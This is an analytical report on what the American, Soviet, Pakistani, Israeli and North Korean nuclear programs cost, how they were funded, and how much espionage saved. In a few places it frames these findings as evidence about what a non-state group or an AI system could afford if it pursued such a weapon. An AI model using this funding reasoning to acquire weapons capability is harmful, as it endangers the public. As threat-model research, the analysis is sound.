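The United States spent about $300 billion on the Second World War, by Wellerstein's figure, so the bomb's cost was less than 1 percent of that. In 1996 dollars, Brookings compares the $20 billion spent on the bomb through August 1945 with $24 billion for small arms, not counting ammunition, and $64 billion for tanks. The B-29, which carried the atomic bombs, also cost more than the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein puts it at $2.5 billion (about $46 billion in 2025 dollars), based on 3,970 aircraft at about $640,000 each, before development costs.

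Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, or about 0.2 percent of the American labour force. Because so many people left, the project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of these were made before the war ended, although some people may have been hired more than once. Staff were spread almost as unevenly as the money. In April 1945, Oak Ridge had about 79,000 construction workers and operators, Hanford had 6,500 operators, and Los Alamos had about 6,100 employees.

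Oak Ridge probably used less than one-seventh of all the electricity produced in the country, a figure from Gosling's history that is often used to show the project's size. Wellerstein thinks the figure is much too high, and cites records found by another researcher, Cameron Reed, that put the share at about 0.9 percent.

The bomb was a small share of war spending largely because the war was so expensive. In August 1944, its busiest month, the project spent $111 million (about $2 billion in 2025 dollars). Very few organisations could have sustained close to that rate of spending, even if they could eventually have raised the full sum.

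### What the accounts leave out

The best-known cost left out of the project's total is the Army Air Forces' program to modify 46 B-29s and train their crews. It cost $76 million in 1996 dollars, or about $155 million in 2025 dollars. Treating the $76 million as wartime dollars gives $1.4 billion, about nine times too high. The $76 million apparently excludes the price of the aircraft, which at $640,000 each would have cost another $29 million in wartime dollars (about $540 million in 2025 dollars). Adding both costs would raise the project's total by only about 2 percent.

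Other omissions are harder to price. The British government had paid for important early work by its scientists, and a British report in 1941 helped persuade Washington that a bomb was feasible. The accounts also barely reflect the value of being able to take land, borrow silver from the Treasury and get priority for scarce materials.

The government also took on the contractors' risks. Bush's 1942 report recommended that the government cover every loss, injury claim and lawsuit arising from the work, including claims made many years later. He wrote that one possible accident, which he considered very unlikely, would destroy all life over a large area. The cost table does not include the value of this guarantee.

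## What did the Soviet bomb cost, and how much did espionage save?

The Americans paid for several ways of making fissile material because nobody knew which would work. When the Soviet Union began its crash program in August 1945, its leaders knew that a bomb was possible, and their spies had told them a good deal about how the Americans had built one. If knowledge can replace money in a weapons program, the Soviet program should show the savings. This matters for AI because an AI system would probably have far more knowledge than plants or staff.

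### The ruble figures

Historians have no firm ruble total for 1945 to 1949. Russian archivists have published many volumes of the project's documents, but Artemov (2020), in *Components of Success of the Soviet Atomic Bomb Project*, writes that only very general data exist on the project's cost to the country. His best figure, which draws partly on the work of the historian Nikolai Simonov, is that the project took 3 percent of all Soviet capital investment in 1946–50 and 4 percent in 1951–55.

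Converting those shares to rubles takes some guesswork. Soviet ministries invested roughly 115 billion rubles in 1953, and 4 percent of that each year for five years is about 23 billion. Investment was lower in the late 1940s, so 3 percent over the earlier five years should come to less than about 17 billion. The project's own documents give a firmer number, but for the period just after the first test. In October 1949 the government approved a plan to produce 153 weapons by the end of 1954.

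| Figure | Rubles | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of investment, 1946–50 | Under 17 billion (rough) | Construction and equipment | Running costs, and suppliers' investment in their own plants |
| Share of investment, 1951–55 | About 23 billion (rough) | The same | The same |
| Plan for 1950–54 | 20 billion, raised to 27 billion a year later | Investment in the atomic industry | Running costs, which the planners never calculated |
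| Rewards for the first bomb, October 1949 | 16.5 million | Cash prizes and bonuses | Earlier payments |

According to Artemov, actual investment in 1950–54 exceeded the 27 billion rubles. The last row comes from Kozlov's *Bonuses for Scientific Work on Special Government Assignments* (2024). Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, and Yulii Khariton, who ran its weapons laboratory, each received 1 million rubles, a furnished house and a dacha. The bonuses were fortunes for the scientists, but together they came to less than a thousandth of the investment plan.

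Even complete accounts would leave out some of the cost. In September 1948 the project's managers wanted a half-built car factory in Novosibirsk for a uranium plant. The government ordered the car industry's ministry, which nobody had consulted, to hand over the site and all its buildings. The ministry had already spent 60 million rubles on the factory, and that money might never have appeared in the bomb project's accounts.

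Converting to dollars would add another error, because the Soviet government set the exchange rate by decree. In March 1950 it changed the official rate from 5.3 to 4 rubles per dollar. The 27 billion rubles come to $5.1 billion at the old rate and $6.8 billion at the new one (about $68 billion and $90 billion in 2025 dollars).

At the average Soviet wage, 27 billion rubles would have paid for about 3.75 million years of work. Artemov mentions a student trainee at the weapons laboratory who earned 1,750 rubles a month, nearly three times the national average, which implies average pay of around 600 rubles a month.

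Artemov also reports estimates, which he calls very approximate, that the first Soviet and American bombs cost about the same, and that American spending on the atomic program from 1941 to 1950 roughly equalled Soviet spending from 1945 to 1953. He takes this as evidence that a command economy could sometimes be efficient. Any such comparison depends on how rubles are converted into dollars, so it cannot show that the Soviet bomb cost as much as the American one, but it doesn't support the idea that the Soviet bomb was cheap either.

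### Six hundred thousand people

Head counts avoid the currency problem. David Holloway, a Stanford historian who wrote the standard account of the Soviet project, estimates that it employed perhaps a thousand people in early 1945. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) gives official figures for 1951.

| Work, 1951 | People |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
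| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | Over 100,000 |
| Construction | Over 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium production and similar sites | About 100,000 |
| Total | Over 600,000 |

The Manhattan Project peaked at about 125,000 workers. Much of the difference comes from mining, since the Americans could buy ore from the Belgian Congo. Without the miners and prospectors, the Soviet figure is around 300,000, still more than twice the American peak. The Soviet count also dates from two years after the first test, when the country was expanding production, so the first bomb probably took fewer people.

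The CIA had little access to the Soviet bomb program, but it estimated the size of the workforce to the right order of magnitude. In 1950 it thought that as many as 460,000 people were working on the bomb, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book. That is about three-quarters of the official figure for 1951, though the two counts may not cover the same workers.

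The head count also allows a rough estimate of the running costs that the 1949 plan left out. At average pay, the 400,000 people who were not builders would have cost about 2.9 billion rubles a year, a little over half the planned average investment of 5.4 billion a year. The true payroll could have been lower, because many of the miners were forced labourers, or higher, because the project paid its engineers and scientists well above average.

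### What the spies supplied

Espionage first supplied confidence that a bomb could be built. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British government report that concluded a bomb was feasible within a few years. The Soviet government did nothing with it at first. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap meant to draw the country into wasting enormous sums. When Kurchatov read the report in late 1942, he judged a bomb much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

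Later reports gave the Soviets an approach that was proven to work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, described the American plutonium bomb in detail, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy it because they were under pressure to be quick. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa argued that the Soviet Union could never catch up with its rivals by relying on foreign work, but Beria, Kurchatov and eventually Stalin thought an independent route was more likely to fail.

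Spies also helped the scientists avoid dead ends. In a letter quoted by Carnegie Quarterly, Kurchatov told a senior official that the intelligence had allowed his team "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". He had some reason to praise the intelligence generously, since the official was one of the few who could get him more. Still, the letter was secret, and he gained no public credit by crediting spies with part of the achievement.

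Soviet scientists had to work out much of the stolen information again. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let them do the work themselves. He gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition. When the history came out around the end of the Soviet period, scientists who had believed they solved the problems unaided found it awkward to learn how much Kurchatov and Khariton had known.

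The American government made some of the same knowledge public. In August 1945, within days of Hiroshima, it published an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth report explained which ways of producing fissile material the project had pursued and how large the industrial effort had been. It withheld the weapon's design and most of the chemistry and plant engineering. A Russian translation followed within months. The news that several methods had worked at full scale was valuable to a planner deciding where to put money. Hiroshima had already settled the most expensive doubt, whether a bomb would work at all.

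Espionage would have been little use to a country without physicists. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, describes a strong pre-war research community, with Europe's first cyclotron and several institutes working on the nucleus. He objects to post-Soviet books that present KGB agents as the bomb's real creators. Holloway likewise thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage, but more slowly.

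### How much time did it save?

Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, so espionage would have saved roughly one and a half to three years. This estimate is counterfactual, and the evidence for it is incomplete. Zhang (2023) notes that hundreds of Soviet intelligence documents are now public but nobody has yet studied the subject systematically.

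The test came far sooner than Washington expected. According to the foreword to Shamberg's study, American policy had assumed that a usable Soviet weapon was about a decade away. But the Soviet project was behind its own schedule. Kurchatov had originally promised results in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss its dates.

A lack of uranium held up the project, and missing secrets contributed little to the delay. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. It found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany only in 1946, and Artemov says that Eastern Europe later supplied 80 percent of the project's raw material. Before that, Khariton had helped find about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. He later said that Kurchatov estimated the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If Kurchatov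 was right, the find saved nearly as much time, at that stage, as the lower estimate for all the espionage.

A Moscow factory decided it could not make graphite of the required purity and began delivering substandard material, which threatened the whole plutonium program until the managers forced a solution. Problems at the first plutonium production reactor shut it down for a year, according to Holloway. The large uranium enrichment plant, which cost billions of rubles, could not deliver the required product in September 1949 and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

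These shortages matter because saving time on one task speeds up a program only if other tasks are waiting for it. Economists would call uranium, and later working plants, the binding constraint, meaning the shortage that limits a program so that more of anything else would not help. Fuchs's description of the bomb reached Moscow in 1945, but the Soviet Union had no plutonium for a bomb until 1949. Khariton's laboratory could have used that wait to do some of the design work that Fuchs spared it, without delaying the test.

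That argument goes too far if it implies that espionage saved no time. Arkadii Kruglov, who worked in the Soviet atomic industry for many years, writes in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, the book discussed in Holloway (2004), that intelligence helped with several parts of the industry and not only with the weapon. Because planners knew early that the plutonium route worked, they could start the slow construction sooner and with more confidence. On this evidence, a saving of one or two years seems reasonable. A saving of three years would require almost everything the spies supplied to have shortened the work that was holding up the rest.

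Stolen information helped the Soviet Union far less with the hydrogen bomb than with the atomic bomb, which the Americans had already built and tested. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but the United States had not yet made one work. Soviet leaders showed these ideas to one group of physicists and kept them from another, which included Andrei Sakharov. The first design that the Soviet Union tested, in 1953, was based on Sakharov's concept.

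### Could knowledge replace money?

The Soviet leaders used stolen information to build the bomb faster, but there is little sign that they used it to spend less. Finishing early can save money if the workers are then sent home. After testing its first bomb in August 1949, however, the Soviet Union moved straight into mass production, and two years later the project employed over 600,000 people. Kruglov, as Holloway summarises him, links the pressure for quick results to environmental damage and neglect of workers' health and safety.

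The Manhattan Project's budget shows roughly how much a perfectly informed imitator might have saved. The table uses that budget but leaves out overhead and heavy water, which together made up about 3 percent of it.

| Part of the American budget | Share | Could knowledge replace it? | What the Soviet Union did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and weapon design | 9% | In part | Copied the first bomb, but repeated much of the research |
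| Uranium enrichment, with Oak Ridge's town and utilities | 61% | Yes, for a first bomb, by relying on plutonium alone | Built enrichment plants anyway |
| Plutonium production | 21% | Only some mistakes and redesign | Built the plants, with long delays |
| Uranium and other special materials | 5% | No | Mined on a huge scale |

The United States spent $171 million (about $3.1 billion in 2025 dollars) on research and weapon design. Stolen documents could not have saved the Soviets more than that in the laboratory, and they probably saved much less. The American enrichment plants and the town around them cost nearly seven times as much as research and design. A government that fully trusted its spies could have skipped enrichment and built only the plutonium plants for its first bomb.

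The Soviet Union passed up most of that saving by pursuing every route, as the Americans had, and it even set rival factories to design the same machines. Artemov thinks managers did this partly to make their contractors compete. An electromagnetic enrichment plant opened at the end of 1950, proved much less efficient than gaseous diffusion, and soon closed, although a weapons factory took over its buildings. The enrichment program was more than a backup, because the government wanted a large arsenal and could use both enriched uranium and plutonium. Reliable knowledge of which route to skip might be worth considerably more to a group that wanted only one weapon than it was to Stalin.

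Even then, the group would have to pay for the route it chose. A description of a working plant does not include tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. Soviet engineers had to acquire it on their own equipment, while the reactors stood idle and the enrichment plant produced material they could not use. Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Yet after Beria's arrest in 1953, one of the project's managers complained that Beria used to tell them they were spending too much and should stay within the five-year plan.

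## How did Pakistan and Israel pay for their nuclear programs?

Neither Pakistan nor Israel could have afforded a program on the American or Soviet scale. Both wanted fairly few bombs and bought much of the technology from countries that had already developed it. Pakistan relied mainly on its own budget and on friendly governments. Israel paid for part of its reactor with secret donations from wealthy people abroad. Neither government has published financial accounts of its program.

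### Four figures for Pakistan

Asim Bashir Khan collected most of the published estimates for Pakistan in his Carnegie paper. Four of them show how far apart they are.

| Figure | What it covers | Then-year dollars | 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the prime minister, 1975 | Uranium plants and the start of weapon design | $450 million | $2.7 billion |
| A.Q. Khan, 2009 | Apparently his enrichment laboratory alone | $20 million to $25 million a year | $49 million to $140 million a year, depending on the date |
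| An unnamed Pakistani official | Nuclear weapons and missiles since the early 1970s | $3.2 billion | At most about $11 billion |
| Hari Sud, 2004 | The whole nuclear program, 1978–89 | $12 billion | About $38 billion |

Sud's figure works out to $1 billion a year, ten times the official's yearly average and at least forty times A.Q. Khan's budget.

A.Q. Khan gave his figure in an Urdu television interview, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) obtained in a US government translation. Asim Bashir Khan dates the budget to 1990, but A.Q. Khan names no year in the transcript, Aaj News Television's *Dr Abdul Qadeer Khan Discusses Nuclear Program in TV Talk Show* (2009). He says the money went on finding a site, buying land, hiring scientists and ordering materials from abroad, which suggests the late 1970s. A dollar bought more than twice as much then as in 1990, so the date greatly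 affects the conversion.

He also said that 25 years of work had cost less than half of 58 billion rupees, or under 29 billion. The rupee fell from about 10 to the dollar in the late 1970s to more than 50 by 2000, so 29 billion rupees could be anywhere from about $550 million to $2.9 billion. The lower end fits his yearly figure, which comes to $500 million to $625 million over 25 years.

A.Q. Khan wanted to show that Pakistan's program had been cheap, and he was not a careful witness. He told the interviewer that his team had worked without any foreign help, but he also described buying equipment from European suppliers and running a missile venture with China.

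It is also unclear which years the official's $3.2 billion figure covers, and no breakdown supports the total. Asim Bashir Khan reads it as covering four decades. But a chronology published in 2011 quotes the official as saying that the weapons had taken 2 percent of the national budget and 7.8 percent of the defence budget for 32 years, and 32 years from the early 1970s ends soon after 2000. The two percentages are at least consistent with each other, since they imply that defence took about 26 percent of the national budget, close to the 28 percent that another study gives for 2013–14.

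Sud breaks his estimate into $5 billion for buying and installing hardware, $2 billion for labour, $2 billion for utilities and infrastructure, $1.5 billion for training, $1 billion for project management and $0.5 billion for other costs, including those the army absorbed. The amounts are round, and he sets project management at about 12 percent of installed cost. Engineers use allowances like that to price a plant before it is built, so the table looks more like a price quote for a hypothetical program than a record of spending.

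### Why the figures differ so much

The three lower figures mostly differ in scope. If A.Q. Khan's laboratory cost $500 million to $625 million over 25 years, it accounted for 16 to 20 percent of the official's $3.2 billion. That is a believable share for one laboratory in a program that also included missiles, reactors and a separate weapon design team. The 1975 request covered several facilities, so it could easily equal about twenty years of one laboratory's budget.

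The official's total is barely a quarter of Sud's, even though it includes missiles, which Sud's table doesn't list, and covers a much longer period. The gap must therefore come mainly from prices and assumptions rather than scope. For instance, Sud's allowance for each scientist was far above Pakistani military pay.

Sud's total also looks too large for Pakistan's defence budget. If $3.2 billion was 7.8 percent of defence spending, the budget averaged about $1.3 billion a year, and Sud's program would have taken three-quarters of it. Defence spending in the 1980s was probably above that average, but a share anywhere near three-quarters would have left little for an army preparing to fight India. Sud's total could be right only if Pakistan received very large foreign gifts or hid the spending elsewhere in the budget.

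The lower figures agree fairly well, but they all come from people inside the program, who had reasons to make it look affordable. They probably also leave out land, soldiers and other things the army supplied. The true cost could plausibly be two or three times the official's figure, but even that would be below Sud's figure, which covers only twelve years.

None of the four includes the civil program that came first. Pakistan spent $67.5 million on nuclear work between 1960 and 1968 and set aside another $83.3 million for a power reactor at Karachi (very roughly $700 million and $850 million in 2025 dollars). According to the Nuclear Museum's *Pakistani Nuclear Program* (2018), the country's atomic energy commission sent hundreds of students abroad for training in this period. The weapons program could later recruit from this workforce without having paid to train it.

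### What Pakistan spends now

Estimates of current spending are closer together. Asim Bashir Khan gives his own and quotes four others, by Blair and Brown; Zia Mian, a physicist who studies nuclear policy; Mian and M. V. Ramana; and Ramesh Thakur and John Page. The table also includes ICAN's latest figure.

| Estimate | Year | Then-year dollars | 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and Brown, weapons and missiles | 2009 | $781 million | $1.2 billion |
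| Mian, without health and environmental costs | 2011 | $800 million | $1.1 billion |
| Thakur and Page, full cost | 2011 | $2.2 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Mian and Ramana | 2012 | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Asim Bashir Khan, including civil nuclear power | 2014–15 | $1.15 billion | $1.6 billion |
| ICAN | 2025 | $1.49 billion | $1.49 billion |

The estimates vary partly because some include damage to health and the environment. Mian's estimate rises from $800 million to as much as $2 billion when he includes this damage.

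ICAN estimates Pakistan's nuclear spending at 10 percent of its military spending, which was about 3.6 trillion rupees in 2025. This share has better support than the one ICAN uses for North Korea, because a parliamentary report gave 9.8 percent for 2016. But ICAN applies the same share each year, so the 18 percent rise it reports since 2024 reflects only changes in the military budget and the exchange rate.

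After adjusting for inflation, one year of this spending is more than half of what the scientists requested in 1975 to start the program. ICAN estimates the arsenal at 170 weapons, so most of today's spending is on things a first bomb did not need.

### Did Libya and Saudi Arabia pay?

Writers on the Pakistani bomb have often named Libya and Saudi Arabia as its funders. The best-supported claim, though also the vaguest, is that Saudi Arabia gave Pakistan general financial help, which made the program easier to afford. Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who had worked in the organisation that controls Pakistan's arsenal, says this in his history *Eating Grass* (2012). He knew many of the participants and had little reason to invent foreign help.

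The evidence that Saudi Arabia paid for the bomb itself is weaker. It comes largely from Mohammed al-Khilewi, a Saudi diplomat who sought asylum in the United States in 1994, and from unnamed officials quoted in the press. Because al-Khilewi was seeking asylum, he had a reason to offer the US government valuable information.

The claim that Libya gave Pakistan cash for its nuclear program goes back to journalism from around 1980, notably Weissman and Krosney's book *The Islamic Bomb* (1981), which relied heavily on informants. The claim is plausible, because Libya had a motive and plenty of oil money, but the reported sums are too poorly supported to include in a budget.

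When an interviewer asked A.Q. Khan about funding, he said only that funds had been very limited. He named no foreign donor, but that proves little, given what he said about foreign help in general.

How much any gift mattered depends on which total is right. A $100 million gift would have paid for a year of the program at the official's average, but only about five weeks at Sud's.

Foreign governments also helped Pakistan without funding the bomb directly. The United States suspended aid in April 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment work. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that year, it needed Pakistan as a supply route, so it largely ignored the nuclear program and agreed to a new aid package in 1981. Aid for one purpose frees a government's own money for another. A.Q. Khan said that Pakistan could not have built the bomb as early as it did without the Afghan war. China invited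 Pakistani scientists to Beijing and, according to the Nuclear Museum, tested a Pakistani bomb at its own test site in 1990.

In *Trilateral Nuclear Proliferation*, Virmani (2006) lists eight countries from which he says Pakistan obtained designs, parts or equipment, including China, France and the Netherlands. He was an adviser to the Indian government and wrote with open hostility to Pakistan, so his judgements about motives call for more caution than his list of countries.

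### What Israel bought from France

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026) reports that this was still its policy in November 2026. In the late 1950s, Israel began building a reactor complex with French help near Dimona, in the Negev desert, and it made the plutonium for its weapons there.

France had political reasons to help Israel. In the mid-1950s it was fighting an insurgency in Algeria that had the support of Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who was also Israel's enemy. The National Interest's *The Secret History of How Israel Built Nuclear Weapons* (2019) describes how Israel gave France intelligence on Algeria in return for conventional arms. The nuclear deal grew out of that relationship.

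France may have helped Israel as much for emotional reasons as for strategic ones. *The Sampson Option* (Perkovich, 2006), a review of Michael Karpin's book on the Israeli bomb, attributes French help less to state policy than to a few determined people in the nuclear establishment. Many of them wanted to make up for France's part in the Holocaust under the Vichy government.

But Israel had to pay France for the reactor. The National Interest says that nobody knows what Dimona cost in total, but that Israel probably paid France at least $80 million to $100 million in 1960 dollars (about $870 million to $1.1 billion in 2025 dollars). TRANSCEND Media Service's *U.S. Reveals It Has Known About Israel's Nuclear Program* reproduces documents in which France's foreign minister later described the deal to the Americans as a supply agreement, under which France would provide the raw materials and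 receive the plutonium. If both sides had kept to those terms, Israel would have had no plutonium for a bomb.

President Charles de Gaulle ordered an end to French assistance twice between 1958 and 1960, but nuclear officials ignored him. The French and Israeli governments finally agreed that the French state would stop its construction work, while private French companies could continue theirs under their existing contracts.

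Israel could also hire workers from France, which was already building its own reactors, while Pakistan had to train its own team for several years. The Nuclear Museum repeats a claim that as many as 2,500 French citizens were secretly living in Dimona by the end of the 1950s. Israel bought 20 tons of heavy water, which the reactor needed, from Norway.

### Why Israel kept the money off its books

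David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, had two reasons to avoid paying for Dimona from the defence budget. The army was struggling to equip itself against its Arab neighbours, and he feared that its commanders would oppose the project if it took their money, according to The National Interest. He also needed to keep the project secret from foreign governments and at home, where some of Israel's leaders doubted that the country could afford it and could have voted against it if it had appeared in the budget.

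Ben-Gurion turned to private donors instead. According to Karpin's book, as reported by Perkovich, the American businessman Abraham Feinberg ran a secret campaign from 1958 to 1960 that raised about $40 million from "some twenty-five millionaires". That is about $440 million in 2025 dollars, or an average of nearly $18 million per donor. Hogan (2010), in a thesis on Western help for the program, says the donations came from Canada, London, Paris and Wall Street. Donations from abroad also gave Israel, a poor country, foreign currency it needed to pay French contractors.

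Feinberg had made his fortune in hosiery. *Man in the Middle*, a biographical thesis (Rotenberg, 2021), describes him as a confidant and financier of three American presidents. He kept no diary, left no letters for historians and avoided being named in the newspapers. His secrecy made him a good choice for the job, but it also makes the $40 million very hard to check. Most readers get the figure from Karpin, whose book Perkovich thought worthwhile but faulted for badly garbling how nuclear weapons work. The figure is best treated as a rough sum from people who were there.

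### What share did the donors cover?

Forty million dollars would be 40 to 50 percent of the estimated payments to France. But Israel also had to pay for its own scientists, local construction, materials from other countries and all the work done after the French left.

An undated note suggests that the full cost was much higher. Its writer asks whether ministers would have voted for Dimona had they known it would cost $340 million, or about $3 billion to $3.7 billion in 2025 dollars, depending on when in the 1960s the note was written. In *The Secret Handwritten Memos behind Israel's Nuclear Project*, Rabinowitz writes that the author was presumably Pinchas Sapir, the finance minister, whose daughter recognised the handwriting.

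An undisclosed source sent the note to an Israeli historian, and nobody has authenticated it. The archive published it as *Undated, unsigned handwritten note, presumably written by Minister Pinchas Sapir* and warns readers to interpret it sceptically. Still, a finance minister would have been well placed to know the cost, and the Manhattan Project's plants also cost several times their first estimates. If the note is genuine, the donors covered about 12 percent of the cost.

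West Germany may have paid for much of the rest. In March 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz argued that secret German loans had financed a substantial part of Dimona, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany 'secretly financed' much of Israel's Dimona nuclear project, report claims*. Israel was to borrow $50 million a year for ten years at 3.6 percent interest, officially for "Negev development". Bonn transferred nearly 2 billion marks between 1961 and 1973, and a 1989 repayment agreement in effect turned the loans into a gift.

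The planned $500 million was more than Sapir's entire $340 million, so the loans were large enough. The evidence that Germany lent the money is stronger than the evidence that Israel spent it on the reactor. Dimona is in the Negev, but Israel wanted to build many other things there too. Even if Israel spent all of the loans on roads and factories, they would have freed other funds for Dimona, and no outsider can now separate spending on the reactor from spending on development.

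Feinberg's campaign ran from 1958 to 1960, before the first German transfer arrived in December 1961. Private gifts therefore came when the project was newest and had the fewest other sources of money, so their share of the final cost may understate how useful they were.

Israel may also have obtained some uranium without paying for it. In the mid-1960s, American officials found that a uranium plant in Pennsylvania was missing hundreds of pounds of weapons-grade uranium. CNN reports that some intelligence officials believed it had gone to Israel, though nobody has proved this.

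Perkovich writes that Israeli leaders neither tallied the program's costs nor seriously debated them, so a reliable total may not exist even in secret archives. Estimates of current spending are not much more reliable. ICAN's estimate for 2025 is $1.22 billion, which assumes that Israel spends 5 percent of its military budget on nuclear weapons, a share based on the average for nuclear-armed states. Because Israel's military budget has risen sharply since the war in Gaza began, ICAN applies that share to the 2022 budget plus 7 percent. Five percent of Israel's actual military spending of about $48 billion would be $2.4 billion, almost twice ICAN's estimate.

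In 2014 a senior Israeli defence official said that 4.5 billion shekels of that year's budget, about 7 percent of military spending, was for "special means". Avner Cohen, the leading historian of the Israeli program, reads the phrase as a euphemism for large secret projects such as nuclear weapons. Since it could cover other secret projects too, 7 percent is probably closer to an upper limit on the nuclear program's share than to a best guess.

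### A willing seller

The $450 million that Pakistan's scientists requested is about $2.7 billion in 2025 dollars, and the $340 million in the Sapir note is about $3 billion to $3.7 billion. The figures are fairly close, but that may be a coincidence, because the first was an initial request and the second comes from an unverified complaint about the final cost. Both are around a tenth of what the Manhattan Project spent. Neither country had to find out whether a bomb would work or build several kinds of plant at once to discover which was best.

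France sold nuclear technology to both Israel and Pakistan. It agreed to supply Pakistan with a plant for separating plutonium, but governments tightened their export rules after India's nuclear test in 1974, and France never finished the plant. Canada withdrew its support in 1976. Pakistan turned to enriching uranium, using knowledge that A.Q. Khan brought from his work in the Netherlands, and bought the equipment piece by piece. Khan said that when European governments blocked sales, his buyers ordered the same goods through other countries. He later sold the enrichment technology to others.

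Israel's donors are the closer precedent for a group or an AI system that cannot levy taxes. About twenty-five people secretly gave the equivalent of $440 million in three years, a sum that a very successful private organisation could raise today. But Feinberg's donors were funding a project of Ben-Gurion's government, which already had a contract with the French, a site in the desert and the authority to keep people away from it.

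## What does North Korea spend, and where does the money come from?

North Korea has published no accounts of its nuclear program. Outside estimates of its total spending on the program up to about 2013 range from $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion. The country has been under UN sanctions over the program since 2006, and it increasingly gets its foreign money by theft.

### Why the totals differ sixfold

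In January 2016 the news agency UPI reported that South Korean military and intelligence officials estimated nuclear weapons had cost North Korea $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion up to its third test, in 2013. Lee Tae-hoon's *3,000 experts run NK nuclear program* gives an anonymous nuclear expert's itemised estimate from 2012, which was at least $6.58 billion. The table compares the expert's items with the officials', using the fuller list in Yang's *How Much Did North Korea Spend on Missiles Despite Economic Failure*.

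| Item | Expert, 2012 | Officials, to 2013 test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities, including enrichment | $2.01 billion | $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion | $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion |
| Research | $310 million | $100 million to $200 million | $110 million to $210 million |
| Weapon building | $1.34 billion | Not listed | $1.34 billion |
| Testing | $200 million | $160 million to $230 million | Almost none |
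| Operation | $2.72 billion | Not listed | $2.72 billion |
| Total | $6.58 billion | $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion | $5.1 billion to $5.5 billion |
| Total in 2025 dollars | $9.2 billion | $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion | About $7 billion to $8 billion |

Operation and weapon building account for 74 to 80 percent of the gap between the two estimates. The officials listed neither, so their total mainly covers construction. Most of the remaining gap is in facilities, where the expert counted uranium mines and refining plants that the officials' list does not mention. The two estimates nearly agree on testing, although Yang describes that item as manufacturing experiments, so it may include a little weapon building.

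A third range, $1.1 billion to $3.2 billion (about $1.5 billion to $4.3 billion in 2025 dollars), comes from a South Korean government analysis. The top of the range probably includes missiles, while the bottom does not, because South Korean officials also put missile development at $1.7 billion, and adding that to their upper nuclear figure gives exactly $3.2 billion. VOA's *N. Korea Overcomes Poverty, Sanctions With Cut-Price Nukes*, a Reuters story, presents the whole range as nuclear spending.

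These totals largely predate the more powerful weapons North Korea has tested since. A South Korean researcher told UPI that work on a hydrogen bomb could easily have pushed the cost above $1.5 billion by January 2016.

The expert also assumed that North Korea had no difficulty getting technology and materials. He said the country would have spent "much more money" if it had to buy on the black market and hide its facilities, but he did not say how much. North Korea did have to do both, and its suppliers included A.Q. Khan. A secret buyer pays middlemen, loses some shipments and cannot easily return faulty goods. In the Office of Technology Assessment's hypothetical examples, the secret program cost at least ten times as much as the open one. That ratio is too rough to apply to North Korea, but it suggests that the cost the expert left out could be large.

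### What the missiles cost

The officials' $1.7 billion for missiles is about $2.3 billion in 2025 dollars. According to Yang, South Korea's intelligence service gave a narrower estimate in 2016, that North Korea had spent 1.0268 trillion won after a failed satellite launch in 2012.

That figure looks more precise than it is. At 1,208 won to the dollar, its three parts come to exactly $400 million for a launch site, $300 million for missile development and $150 million for a satellite. The agency, or whoever supplied its figures, apparently converted round dollar estimates into won. The $850 million total is about $1.1 billion in 2025 dollars, and nearly two-thirds of it went to the launch site and satellite.

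Other estimates are much lower. Yuri Karash, a Russian space specialist who observed the 2012 launch, put the cost of making the rocket and satellite at $50 million to $60 million (about $70 million to $84 million in 2025 dollars). A Japanese newspaper reported that North Korea's ruling party had told its members that a launch required $30 million. The estimates differ partly in what they cover, since developing a rocket costs more than making one. The party also had a reason to make launches sound affordable, because the country was short of food.

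Once a missile exists, firing it is fairly cheap. Bruce Bennett, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, estimated in 2022 that launching an intercontinental missile cost North Korea $20 million to $30 million (about $22 million to $33 million in 2025 dollars), and a short-range one $3 million to $5 million (about $3.3 million to $5.5 million).

### Cheap labour and home-made parts

North Korea makes much of what other countries would have to import. The Nautilus Institute's *Assessing North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Capability* traces this to the 1970s, when Kim Il-sung wanted the country to supply its own energy and officials began looking at ways to use its plentiful uranium and graphite. Experts quoted in the Reuters story credited home-grown technology and "virtually free labor" for the program's low cost.

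Wages could greatly affect the program's cost, judging by the expert's own figures. He said about 3,000 specialists worked on the program, and a North Korean minister reportedly gave the same number when he asked South Korea to compensate them for losing their jobs. At the average state pay that ICAN cites, $1,393 a year, their pay would total about $4.2 million a year, or roughly $100 million over 25 years. That is 4 percent of the $2.72 billion the expert allowed for operation. North Korea would have had to pay each specialist about $36,000 a year to spend the whole sum on their salaries.

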